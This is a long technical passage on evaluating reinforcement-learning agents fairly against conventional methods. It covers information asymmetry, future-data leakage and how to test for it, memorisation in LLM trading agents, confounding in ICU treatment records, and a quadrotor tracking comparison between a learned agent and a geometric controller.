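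The agent's hedge differed from the practitioner's mainly in holding more of the second option, an average of 0.77 units instead of 0.70. The practitioner formula assumes that the implied volatilities of both options move by the same amount. In the Heston model, which generated the training data, the shorter-dated option's volatility moves more, so the hedge needs more of the longer-dated option. A conventional hedge calculated from the Heston model would make a similar correction. Colombi and colleagues did not include one in the S&P 500 test, although they cite a 2022 study in which such hedges did better than practitioner delta-vega hedging on market data. The agent's lower risk may therefore come from the Heston model rather than from learning.

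In the 2025 straddle study, the agent had more information than its benchmark. It received five numbers describing implied volatilities across all strikes and expiry dates, and estimates of how variable these numbers and the index were. The delta-gamma hedge used only the implied volatilities of the options it dealt with. François and colleagues did not train a two-instrument agent without the extra volatility data, so their results cannot show how much that data contributed.

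However, extra inputs can make learning easier without adding information. When François and colleagues removed the straddle's value, delta and gamma from the agent's inputs, its mean squared error during training roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.195, even though the agent could in theory have calculated all three from its other inputs.

An agent can also gain an advantage by learning a correction practitioners already know. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, compared agents with a daily Black–Scholes delta hedge on S&P 500 options from 2015 to 2023. The agents usually held fewer shares than delta prescribed. Implied volatility tends to rise when the index falls, which limits the drop in the option's price and makes it less sensitive to the index than delta suggests. The smaller holding often reduced losses, but in 2023, when the link between the index and volatility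 was unusually weak, it could increase the variance of the results.

Zernikov condensed the agents' policies into short formulas that kept much of their advantage over the delta hedge. In 2017, Hull and White had already published a correction to delta for the same link. To test what learning adds, an evaluator should compare the agent with that corrected delta.

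## Side information and leakage of exogenous inputs

In several of the hedging studies, one method had volatility data that the other lacked. Such data are called side information. A bank that can buy them may reasonably want its agent to use them, but beating a hedge that lacks them reveals little about learning. Using tomorrow's share price is leakage, because no bank can have that price in time. If an agent's result depends on it, the result doesn't show how the agent would perform in use.

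Most of the inputs at issue, such as weather, demand and market prices, are exogenous, meaning they affect the outcome but the decisions do not affect them. Researchers test methods on recordings of these inputs, which contain values from after each decision as well as before it.

### Who has an input, and when

| Who has the input | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides could have it, but only one uses it | A public weather forecast that a thermostat on a fixed timetable ignores | For a method claim, add a conventional controller that uses the forecast |
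| Only one side has it | A preview of a drone's path, or an initial placement for a chip's components | Match the inputs, or report results with and without them |
| Only the training process has it | The exact drag on a simulated drone | Allow it, but disclose it and check that the finished agent works without it |
| Nobody has it at decision time | Tomorrow's actual temperature | Remove it, retrain and test again |

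Reinforcement learning often uses some inputs only during training. Many algorithms train a critic, a second neural network that estimates the return from each state. Because the finished agent does not need the critic to fly, designers can give a "privileged" critic quantities that only the simulator knows, such as the exact drag. The agent's information set at decision time stays the same, but training has still exposed the agent to details of the simulator that the engineers who tuned the rival controller may not have had.

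### Why extra information can hurt a learned rule

An optimal rule never does worse with an extra input, because it can ignore it. For a single decision, let I be the inputs a method already has, Y the extra input, a the action and r the reward. Then

$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[\max_a \mathrm{E}(r \mid a, I, Y)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathrm{E}\bigl[\max_a \mathrm{E}(r \mid a, I)\bigr]$$

The left side is the average reward from choosing the best action after seeing both I and Y. It cannot be smaller than the right side, since an agent that sees Y can ignore it. The same holds for a series of decisions, because an agent that sees Y can still use any policy that depends only on I.

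The gain from a forecast can be tiny. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a sailor chooses between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind (probability 0.49), route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. In a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. Without a forecast, the sailor should always take route 2, which averages 26.5 against 74.5 for route 1. With a perfect forecast, the sailor would switch to route 1 in a west wind, saving one unit on 51 per cent of trips and reducing the average only to 25.99.

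The guarantee applies to the best possible rule, but an agent has to learn what each input means from limited experience. In the supply-chain simulations described earlier, one agent did 20 points worse with extra inputs. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in agents trained to restore electricity to critical users after a blackout. The agents controlled a battery and a fuel generator and received forecasts of wind and solar output for the next one, two, four or six hours.

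With perfect forecasts, the agent that saw six hours ahead scored 26.9 and the agent that saw one hour ahead scored 25.2. When the forecasts were poor, the agents with one or two hours of forecasts did better than those with four or six. An optimal six-hour agent would have done at least as well as a one-hour agent, since it could have ignored the last five hours. The researchers explain that the later forecasts were less useful, while the extra inputs still made training harder.

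Extra inputs can also hurt conventional methods. A predictive controller that treats a poor forecast as exact may do worse than a cautious rule with no forecast. Giving the baseline an extra input is therefore fair only if someone also configures the baseline to use it well.

### Three remedies

Suppose a heating agent receives a weather forecast and the existing controller does not. The evaluator can remove the forecast from the agent, give it to the controller, or test each change separately and report both comparisons.

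Removing the forecast tests the method claim with the information practitioners use now. It also suits the system claim for an owner who cannot get a reliable forecast. However, it may hide a strength of learning, which can sometimes use inputs that engineers find hard to model, such as camera images.

Giving the baseline the same forecast tests whether the agent's method is better when both have the information the agent was designed to use. The baseline must then be a method that can use a forecast, such as a predictive controller, because a thermostat with one fixed setting would gain nothing from it. As with objectives, the ability to use an input counts as a benefit of learning only if suitable conventional methods fail to use it well.

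The claim that one method is better has stronger support if that method leads in both matched comparisons rather than just one. Reporting both also shows how much each method gains from the input, and those gains differed a great deal in the supply-chain study.

For a system claim, each system should have the inputs it would have in service, even if they differ, and the evaluator should count what those inputs cost. If a forecast costs £500 a year, the owner could buy it for the agent or for a predictive controller, so comparing the agent only with the old timetable leaves out a serious competitor.

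### Removing an input means retraining

Blanking out a forecast in a trained agent measures how much the agent has come to depend on that forecast, which can greatly overstate how much the forecast helps.

The lunch-box shop gives an extreme case. Suppose the agent receives the expected demand, 100 + X, and has learned to order that number. If the evaluator replaces this input with zero, the agent orders nothing and the shop loses £400 a day on average. An agent trained without the forecast would learn to order 100 boxes, at a cost of £63.8 a day. Replacing the input with zero therefore makes the forecast look worth more than £360 a day, although a shop that already minimises cost without the forecast would save only £25.5 a day by using it.

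The power-restoration study shows the same thing less starkly. Its agents first trained with perfect forecasts and scored about 23.5. When the researchers switched to imperfect forecasts in a second stage, the scores fell immediately, and larger errors made them fall further. After more training, the agents scored between 22.6 and 23.7 at every error level. The second stage also gave the agents more to control and partly reset the critic, so the forecasts do not explain the whole fall and recovery. Still, anyone who had measured only the first drop would have greatly overestimated the harm from forecast errors.

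A fair comparison requires retraining the agent without the exogenous input and searching again for good training settings. The baseline must also be retuned if its inputs change, because its best gains or safety margins may change too.

### Replaying exogenous inputs

Sinclair and colleagues give a formal account of problems in which exogenous inputs are the only source of uncertainty. At step t, the agent knows the current condition of the system, xₜ, and the past exogenous inputs, ξ₁ to ξₜ₋₁. Together these form the state sₜ. The agent chooses an action aₜ, and only then does the next input ξₜ arrive. The system changes according to

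$$x_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

The function f is known, and the agent's choice does not affect ξₜ. In cloud computing, for example, ξ could be customers' requests for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. Where the operator places one request has almost no effect on what customers ask for next.

An evaluator can record a month of requests and replay it for every method. Every method then faces the same demand, so none wins by getting an easier month. Replay stops working if the decisions affect the inputs, as when a fund trades enough to move the market price. The replay file also contains the requests that come after each decision, but a valid policy must depend only on the earlier ones.

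A planner that reads the whole file, including future inputs, can find the best decisions in hindsight. Its result is therefore a bound on performance rather than a fair competitor. Sinclair and colleagues also use such a planner to train a neural network. The planner calculates how well each possible action would have turned out on the recorded future, and the network learns to predict these scores from past inputs alone. After deployment, only the network makes decisions.

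The teacher has to score the actions because a learner that only copies the best one can fail. In the sailing example, route 1 is the better choice on 51 per cent of trips. A learner that copied the most common best choice would always take route 1, and its trips would average 74.5, almost three times as long as under the best policy.

In a simulated data centre with 80 servers, the two networks trained with future data kept 3.7 and 4.3 fewer servers active on average than Best Fit, a common rule that places each virtual machine where it leaves the least spare capacity. The upper bound on this reduction was 5.0 servers. Three ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms used at least half a server more than Best Fit. Training with future data therefore made a large difference, even though no network had access to such data when placing virtual machines.

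But Best Fit may have been at a disadvantage in this simulation, because the operator knew on arrival how long each virtual machine would run and Best Fit does not use that information. The running times were unavailable in a second test, which used recorded requests from five real clusters. The hindsight-trained network still beat the production version of Best Fit by 0.02 to 3.2 servers, and the improvement was statistically significant in three clusters. At least in those three, known running times cannot explain the network's lead.

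### How the future gets into the data

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes the reference time, which a piece of data describes, from the availability time, when someone could first read it. Leaks often come from confusing the two. For example, a company may report its profit for the quarter ending in March only in May, and correct it in August. A researcher who stores the corrected figure under March gives it to the agent five months early.

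The most direct leak is to supply actual weather or prices as "forecasts". Researchers often do this because archives of past weather are easier to find than archives of past forecasts. An agent trained on such data learns to rely completely on its forecasts, and its test score includes the benefit of perfect forecasts.

Rescaling the data can also leak future information. Neural networks usually learn better when their inputs have similar ranges, so researchers might divide a year of share prices by the highest price of that year. A scaled price of 1 then means the share will not rise any higher that year, and an agent can learn to sell at that point. Dividing by the highest price in the training period avoids the leak.

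Information can also leak when an agent is trained and tested on the same recording. An agent that practises repeatedly on one month of weather can learn that a particular cold morning comes before a warm afternoon. Splitting the month at random into training hours and test hours does not help much, because neighbouring hours are so similar. The restoration study trained on 30 days and tested on the following seven, which prevents this kind of memorisation.

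News is especially easy to misdate. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests a simple rule on American shares. The rule buys a share for a day after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook, and shorts it after the opposite news. Many headlines appear just after the market closes at 16:00. If a researcher matches them to prices by calendar date, the rule appears to trade at 16:00 on news from 16:05, and it earns 0.32 per cent per trade. When it trades at the next opening price after the headline, it loses 0.07 per cent per trade.

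Trading at a price set before the news matters as much as seeing the headline early. When Wang showed language-model trading programs the evening's headlines early but made them trade at the next opening price, after the market had already moved, their returns did not measurably improve. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* warns of similar errors in searchable document collections, where an imprecise date can let a program use documents published after the decision date.

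Even the choice of which assets to trade can leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark covers 56 companies that are large today, but nobody knew in January 2020 which companies these would be. Holding them in equal amounts would have returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, compared with 17.2 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

### Tests for leakage

The easiest check is an audit of time stamps. The evaluator records when each input became available and confirms that this was before the decision. Derived inputs, such as averages, become available only when their latest component does. Fonseca automated the audit with a program that inspects each processing step without running it. On a deliberately difficult set of 53 examples, the program caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of the 20 clean examples, because it could not detect that a later value had no effect on the result.

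Another test is to change the future and see whether the present changes. If two recordings ξ and ξ′ contain the same data up to the decision at time t, a method free of leaks satisfies

$$a_t(\xi) = a_t(\xi')$$

The evaluator picks a date, replaces all data that became available after it with random values, and reruns the test with the same random seed. If any decision up to that date changes, the method has used information that was not yet available.

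Passing this test is weaker evidence that there is no leak than failing it is that there is one. A version that checked only selected dates missed 18 of the 33 leaks in Fonseca's set. Some leaks fell between the checked dates. In other cases, the altered value was on the same side of a threshold as the original, so the decision didn't change.

The test dates need to fall on days when the agent makes decisions. Wang's trading programs made decisions every fifth day, but the software placed its three test dates at fixed fractions of the period. None of the 2026 dates fell on a decision day, and the check missed all the leaks lasting a day or less that Wang planted in those runs. After he moved the dates to the nearest decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks across the three periods and raised no false alarms.

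Altering future data cannot expose a leak that happened before the test began. The programs passed Wang's check even though the list of 56 companies reflected their later success. The check would also miss an agent trained on the test recording. If the cost floor is known, a result below it can reveal such leaks.

When the suspect input is a forecast, the evaluator can replace it with one that has realistic errors and see how much of the result survives. Forecasts issued at the time are best. If nobody kept them, the restoration study offers a way to construct substitutes from the recorded output of wind and solar plants. It adds a random error for each step into the future and lets the errors accumulate, so that distant forecasts are less accurate than near ones. Each step's error, as a fraction of the plant's capacity, is

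$$\iota_i \sim N\!\left(0,\; \frac{\pi\,\varepsilon^2}{2T}\right)$$

where T is the number of steps and ε the desired average error at the end. The variances add up to πε²/2 after T steps. The average size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives exactly ε. For six hours in five-minute steps and an ε of 10 per cent, each step adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 per cent of capacity. As each actual value arrives, the method also corrects the remaining forecasts, with most of the correction going to the next two hours.

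These errors are independent and average zero before the method cuts off impossible values. Real forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for hours, for example when a weather front arrives late, so a method that performs well with the artificial errors may still perform badly in real use.

### When the baseline gets perfect forecasts

Unequal information can also favour the baseline. In *Grid-Interactive Multi-Zone Building Control Using Reinforcement Learning with Global-Local Policy Search*, Zhang, Chintala and colleagues (2020) gave two predictive controllers perfect forecasts of outdoor temperature, sunshine and the heat from people and equipment in a simulated five-zone office. The agent received only the previous four hours of outdoor temperatures, and had to infer the rest from the time of day and whether it was a weekday.

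One controller also had an exact model of the building, and the other had a linear approximation. The table gives the average daily cost over ten test days. This cost combines energy use, discomfort and penalties for exceeding a power limit. The limit was much stricter during grid events, when the electricity supplier asks buildings to use less power.

| | Agent | Approximate model, perfect forecasts | Exact model, perfect forecasts |
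|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a grid event | 16.31 | 18.50 | 13.75 |
| Days without | 16.50 | 17.70 | 15.26 |

The agent's cost was 7 to 12 per cent lower than that of the controller with the approximate model. Better weather information cannot explain this lead, because the controller had the better information. With realistic forecasts, the controller would probably have done worse and the agent's lead would have grown. The agent's win is therefore more convincing than the same win would be if both had equal information.

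The agent cost 8 to 19 per cent more than the other controller, but this result is harder to interpret because the gap could be due to the controller's forecasts, its exact model or its planning. The researchers treat this controller as a reference for the best possible performance and acknowledge that perfect forecasts are unrealistic. They would have had to run it with imperfect forecasts to find out how a practical version would compare.

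The paper also describes the agent as having no knowledge of the building model. That is true when the agent makes decisions, but it trained on the exact model used for testing. The predictive controller had only an approximate model, and this difference may account for part of the agent's lead. In a real building, both the controller's model and the agent's training simulator would be imperfect.

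The restoration study varied the forecast error. With perfect forecasts, the better predictive controller scored 27.6 for restoring power and the agents scored 25.2 to 26.9. The controllers were still ahead at an error of 5 per cent, but at larger errors the agents restored power more successfully. The controllers had connected users based on forecasts that proved too high, then had to disconnect them, which carried a heavy penalty. The agents had learned to be more cautious. Testing only perfect forecasts, or only poor ones, would have missed this change in ranking.

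The comparison was still unequal. The researchers trained a separate agent for each error level, so every agent had learned how much to rely on its forecasts. One predictive controller treated the forecasts as exact, and the other kept a fixed reserve of power. Neither controller used the size of the forecast error, although the researchers knew it. To attribute the agents' lead to learning, an evaluator would need to retune the reserve for each error level or use stochastic programming.

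The score also counts only the power restored. The controllers and agents were both supposed to keep voltages within limits, but the controllers violated them for much longer. The controllers relied on a simplified model of the power network, while the agents had trained in the detailed simulator used for the test. Some of the controllers' lead when forecasts were accurate may therefore have come from supplying more power than the network could safely carry.

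### Trading programs that remember the test period

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model to choose which shares to trade. Some developers train the model to do this by reinforcement learning, while others give a general-purpose model prices, news and instructions. Either way, the text used to train the original language model may describe what happened to the market during the test. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that controls on the input data cannot remove knowledge stored in the model itself.

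*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, a model whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their performance in the middle two quarters of 2021, before that cutoff, with their performance in the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose by about 13 per cent in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in the later period and their total returns 50 to 72 per cent lower.

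The agents may have relied on what they remembered about past markets. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models about past prices and market events, the models' average score was 85 to 93 per cent, depending on the type of question. When they altered the prices, news and other data given to the agents, 69 to 82 per cent of the agents' predictions stayed the same. However, an agent that always recommended buying would also make the same predictions after the changes, without remembering anything.

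The size of the fall is less certain. Two periods with the same market return can differ in volatility and in which shares did well. Li and colleagues did not report how a rule without memory would have done in each period. If a simple price-trend rule had also lost half its Sharpe ratio, we could learn little about memory from the fall.

Later studies found that models can have memorized a period without profiting from it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, against 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Yet its forecasts for 2022 did not improve when Wang revealed the companies' names. Across several models, programs returned 1.3 percentage points more in runs with real names and dates than in runs without them, mainly because they followed the market more closely.

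Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid the names and dates of Chinese shares in a similar way. A model given only real share codes and details of its account traded, but it kept all its money in cash when they disguised the codes. Memory clearly affected its behaviour, but its median return from trading was −0.16 per cent, slightly worse than holding cash. To check the disguise, they asked ten language models to identify the shares and dates from the masked data. The best model got both approximately right only 1.5 per cent of the time.

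Memory therefore seems to matter more in some tasks than in others, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also concludes from its survey. Testing only after the training cutoff is the safest approach, but it leaves a short test period that shrinks with each new model. According to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a model's detailed knowledge may also end months before the cutoff its developer gives, which can blur a comparison of results before and after that date.

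Even after removing leaks, researchers must still choose a baseline. In Wang's tests, a trend-following rule that used only prices earned 19.0 per cent in 2026, while no language model averaged more than 8.1 per cent. The rule also beat every model in 2020, although the test used companies that later succeeded, which probably helped a rule that holds on to winners. In 2022 the rule lost 5.9 per cent, and most of the models did better.

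The models had headlines as side information, but these appear to have added nothing. When Wang removed them for two models, the average return changed by −0.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval −3.4 to 2.7). He did not retrain the models, but that matters less here than for most agents because these were general-purpose models that had not learned to trade from these inputs.

### What doctors know and records omit

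In medicine, the practitioner often has more information than the agent. Researchers train an agent on hospital records to recommend treatments, then estimate whether patients would have done better under the agent than under their doctors. The doctors also examine patients, talk to families and know things that nobody enters in the record.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes such a gap in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low. They may stop because a patient is recovering, but often they stop because the patient or family has chosen comfort care over attempts to prolong life. The records used for training have no label for that choice. Studies report that doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining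 treatment from between 0 and 84 per cent of the patients who died in intensive care.

The choice of comfort care is an unmeasured confounder, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines as a hidden factor that affects both the action and what follows. It can mislead an evaluator. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records. Fifty move to comfort care, their doctors stop the drug, and 45 of these patients die. The other fifty stay on the drug, and 15 die. The death rate under the doctors' decisions is 60 per cent, but a policy of always continuing the drug appears to have one of 30 per cent.

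An agent trained on these records would seem to halve mortality. If the patients in comfort care would have died just as often with the drug, true mortality under the agent would still be 60 per cent, and the agent would have overridden the wishes of half the patients. An agent that imitated the doctors could make the opposite mistake and learn to withdraw the drug from very ill patients who wanted full treatment.

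The tests for leaked future data would not find this problem, because the missing information belongs to the present. Researchers also cannot replay patient records as they can weather records, since a different treatment would have changed the patient's later condition. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used reinforcement learning to recommend herbal prescriptions, acknowledges a related weakness: patients whose treatment happened to match the agent's advice may have received better care in general. The agent's recommendations would need a prospective trial before doctors could use them routinely.

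For sepsis patients, hospitals could record when the goal of care changes. Researchers could then leave out the treatment decisions made after that point, or train a separate policy for them, so the agent would no longer learn from choices whose reasons are missing from its data.

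## Equal tuning, training tasks and advance information: a quadrotor study

In a simulator, researchers control what each side receives, so they can equalise several differences at once. They cannot do the same with a doctor, because they cannot give an agent everything the doctor knows. Kunapuli and colleagues made the fullest attempt at equalising conditions in a simulator, using a small drone that has to follow a moving target. They gave a reinforcement-learning agent and a conventional controller the same objective, training tasks and advance information about the target's path.

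The target moves along a Lissajous curve, a looping path on which each coordinate swings back and forth at its own rate. The drone starts up to half a metre from the target along each axis and may face any direction, so it has to reach the target before it can follow it. The tests used two simulated vehicles, a plain quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the target.

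### How the conventional controller works

The baseline is a geometric controller, which consists of two linked feedback loops. A quadrotor's rotors all push along the same axis of its body, so it has to tilt to move sideways. The position loop calculates the acceleration the drone needs:

$$a = -K_p(p-p_d) - K_v(v-v_d) + g\,z + \ddot p_d$$

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript d marks the desired values, g is gravity and z points straight up. The gains K_p and K_v set how strongly the controller corrects errors in position and velocity. The direction of a, together with the desired heading (yaw), determines how the drone should tilt. The attitude loop then calculates how to turn it that way:

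$$\alpha = -K_R\,e_R - K_\omega(\omega-\omega_d) + \alpha_{\mathrm{ff}}$$

where α is the angular acceleration, e_R the error in orientation, ω the rate of rotation and α_ff the angular acceleration that the path itself requires.

The planned acceleration p̈_d, the planned rotation ω_d and α_ff are feedforward terms. They depend on where the path is going, so the controller can act before an error develops. Suppose the target accelerates at a steady 2 m/s² and K_p is 8. Without the planned acceleration, the position error has to supply the 2 m/s², so the drone settles 2/8 = 0.25 metres behind the target. Including the planned acceleration can eliminate this error.

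### What earlier comparisons gave each side

Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed twelve earlier papers on drone tracking. Five studied only conventional controllers and three only agents. The other four compared the two, as follows:

| | Agent | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a stated objective | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Optimised on moving paths | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Used advance information about the path | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4, and 1 in part |

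Only the first of these inequalities, unequal tuning, appears in all four papers. In three of them, neither the agent nor the baseline trained on moving paths or had advance information. The agent had all three advantages only in the fourth, a 2023 paper on a method called DATT. The survey is partial, but it suggests that the usual problem was a hand-tuned baseline.

### The three corrections

The first correction was to tune the controller automatically on the agent's reward. Apart from a scaling factor, this is

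$$r = 15\,e^{-\lVert p-p_d\rVert/\delta} - 4\,|\psi-\psi_d| - 0.05\,\lVert v-v_d\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert\omega-\omega_d\rVert$$

where ψ is the yaw and δ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. A perfect flight scores 15. The controller has four kinds of gain on three axes, and using the same values for the two horizontal axes reduces the twelve gains to eight. Kunapuli and colleagues tuned them by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings to try.

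The second correction was to optimise both the controller and the agent on Lissajous curves instead of on hovering. The third was to give both of them the next ten points of the path. The controller estimates the derivatives it needs from the differences between these points, while the agent receives the points directly and has to learn how to use them.

To measure each correction, the researchers removed them one at a time and retuned or retrained the method. These are the average rewards over 1,000 trials on Lissajous curves for the vehicle with an arm:

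| Version | Controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three corrections | 13.79 | 13.62 |
| Gains tuned by hand | 13.49 | – |
| Optimised on hovering | 13.70 | 13.49 |
| No advance information | 11.94 | 11.56 |

Advance information matters far more than the other two. If only the agent had received it, the agent would have led by 1.68 points, whereas it is 0.17 behind in the fair comparison. The agent would also have beaten the hand-tuned controller, but by only 0.13 points. It would still have lost to the controller tuned on hovering. Kunapuli and colleagues write that each inequality can produce misleading conclusions, but on this vehicle's reward only two change the winner. The effects might be larger if a comparison lacked several corrections at once, as the forecast and the safety margin interacted in the lunch-box example.

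The controller leads whether both sides have the advance information or neither does, but the agent gains more accuracy from it. The agent's position error falls from 0.41 to 0.12 metres and the controller's from 0.32 to 0.14, so the agent tracks position better than the controller when both have the information and worse when neither does.

Predictive control benefits from advance information too. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) simulated six conventional controllers and no agents. Without a preview, their predictive controller planned as though the target would stay where it was. The preview cut its error on a smooth point-to-point move from 16.9 centimetres to 0.3.

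### Why the training task can matter more than this

Tuning on the wrong task made the controller only 0.10 points worse here, but the effect can be much larger. In *TACO*, Sanghvi, Folk and colleagues (2025) tuned a geometric controller separately for four simulated paths of similar shape and increasing speed, then tested each set of gains on every path. On the fastest path, the average error was 0.75 metres with gains tuned for the slowest path and 0.28 metres with gains tuned for the fastest.

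The penalty was probably smaller for Kunapuli and colleagues because their hovering task started the drone up to two metres from its goal along each axis, so gains that did well at hovering also had to handle large, fast corrections.

Gains tuned for one path can also perform poorly on another. In the tests by Sanghvi and colleagues, gains tuned for the fastest path gave an error of 0.087 metres on the slowest path, about seven times the 0.012 metres achieved with gains tuned for the slowest path. The targets on the Lissajous curves range from almost stationary to 6 metres per second along a single axis. A controller's eight fixed gains have to be a compromise across these speeds, whereas a neural network can learn to respond differently to slow and fast paths.

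That flexibility may explain part of the agent's performance, but a conventional controller can also change its gains in flight. TACO chooses them using a learned model that predicts how well the quadrotor will follow the next stretch of path with each set of gains. Engineers can also write rules that switch gains based on speed. An evaluator who wants to credit learning with the ability to adapt should therefore include a controller with variable gains in the comparison.

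### The best agent against the best controller

With all three corrections in place, Kunapuli and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each vehicle. The errors below are root-mean-square averages, which give large errors extra weight:

| | Agent, plain | Controller, plain | Agent, with arm | Controller, with arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (maximum 15) | 14.20 | 13.45 | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| Position error (m) | 0.119 | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
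| Yaw error (rad) | 0.274 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.405 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the controller beats the agent on reward and that the agent has only a slight advantage in position error. This is true of the vehicle with an arm, but on the plain quadrotor the agent wins on all three measures. There, the agent falls 0.80 points short of a perfect score and the controller falls 1.55 short.

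Both gaps in reward are too large to be chance variation across 1,000 trials. The difference of 0.17 on the vehicle with an arm is at least three standard errors, and the difference of 0.75 on the plain quadrotor is about fourteen. But these figures describe particular trained agents, and the gap of 0.17 might disappear with another training run.

The controller scored higher with the arm than without it. The researchers had expected the arm to hurt it, because it steers the vehicle's centre of mass and not the tip of the arm. On the plain quadrotor, the controller's position error averaged 0.158 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres. This suggests that a minority of bad flights raised the average, so the agent's advantage there may come partly from avoiding such flights.

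### Fast response and steady tracking

The two methods fly differently in ways that can't be seen from the averages. The agent closes the initial gap faster but leaves a small error, while the controller takes longer to bring its typical error to zero. Shorter trials and larger initial displacements therefore favour the agent, and longer trials favour the controller. Trial length affects the score much as the weight ω did in the heating examples, although neither method's objective includes it.

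To test fast response on its own, Kunapuli and colleagues had the vehicle with an arm catch thrown balls. They used the methods they had optimised for hovering, where advance information makes little difference because the target stays still. They also trained a second agent that, like the controller, observed only the centre of mass. The columns show how long the vehicle had to reach the ball:

| Balls caught | 0.79 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 s | 1.99 s |
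|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent observing the arm's tip | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Agent observing the centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| Controller | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

The agents caught far more balls than the controller unless they had about two seconds. The second agent, which was given only the centre of mass, still caught 72 per cent of the fastest balls against the controller's 30, so the controller's choice of reference point can't explain its slow response. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the controller's two-loop structure may be the cause.

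This is good evidence for the method claim against geometric control, at least on a task that rewards speed. However, nobody tuned the gains for catching, and a team that did might get better results by accepting some overshoot or rougher flight to arrive sooner. The agents had not trained on catching either, so training on it might raise their success rates too.

### Training on the wrong physics

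The main results use simplified physics in which the motors respond instantly. Kunapuli and colleagues repeated the tracking test on a simulated drone whose motors take time to change speed and have a maximum thrust. They tested methods optimised under each kind of physics:

| Optimised under | Agent's reward | Controller's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple physics | 2.94 | 12.71 |
| Realistic physics | 13.05 | 12.60 |

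The agent trained on simple physics failed almost completely, with an average position error of 0.86 metres. It had probably learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. The controller performed about equally well either way. An agent trained on the realistic motors did best, but it beat the controller by only about a third of a point.

A team might therefore choose the agent if it trusts its simulator, but it has good reason to prefer the controller if it doesn't. The choice of simulator can also determine the result of a comparison. If an evaluator trains the agent on the same physics used in the test and an engineer tunes the controller elsewhere, the test won't expose the agent's worst weakness, its sensitivity to errors in the simulator.

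In another test, Kunapuli and colleagues trained the agent and tuned the controller while randomly varying the plain quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20 per cent. The agent scored 13.56 and the controller scored 12.16. The agent's lead almost doubled, from 0.75 to 1.40. Their project page describes the controller as more robust to such variation, but by their own figures it was less robust.

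The controller may have lost partly because it lacked an integral term, a standard component that responds to accumulated error. When a drone is 10 per cent heavier than its controller assumes, the thrust falls short of the weight, and with a K_p of 8 the drone sags about 12 centimetres below its target. An integral term would gradually remove the sag. Dao and colleagues also varied the mass and thrust, and added a six-second push. Their tuned geometric controller, which had no integral term, had an average error of 0.34 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a similar controller that had one.

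In the published abstract, Kunapuli and colleagues state that geometric control performs "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". The results are less favourable to geometric control than that. The RL agent has the higher reward on the plain quadrotor, with realistic motors and with varied physics, provided it trained on the right simulator. In the main tests, however, the remaining gaps of 0.17 and 0.75 points are well below the 1.68 points that unequal advance information alone could create.

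### How equal the tuning was

Both sides optimised the same reward, but with very different resources. The agent's neural networks have 275,717 adjustable numbers and trained for 200 million simulated steps. The controller has eight gains, and Kunapuli and colleagues do not report how many settings the search tried. They also adjusted the agent's training by hand. In particular, they found they had to shrink δ from 0.8 to 0.1 metres during training for the agent to combine agility with accuracy.

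Fairness depends on whether more tuning would still have improved either side, not on whether both have the same number of parameters, because needing only eight gains is itself an advantage for a controller. One result suggests that the tuning was sometimes incomplete. Many earlier papers used an integral term in place of feedforward, so the researchers also tuned a controller of that kind. It scored 9.96 on the hovering task, while the same controller without the integral term scored 13.76. Setting the integral gain to zero turns the first controller into the second, so the first controller's best setting must score at least as high. Unless the search excluded values near zero, it missed a much better setting.

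Dao and colleagues did give every method the same number of trials. They tried twelve settings for each controller, including its original one, and tested the best on 50 simulated flights. The table gives average position errors in metres for four of their controllers. Linear-quadratic control was also the baseline for the reactor and the underwater vehicle. Sliding-mode control applies a strong correction whenever a combined error in position and velocity leaves a narrow band.

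| Controller | Original settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| Feedback with integral term | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Predictive, no preview | 0.396 | 0.377 |
| Sliding-mode | 1.105 | 0.115 |

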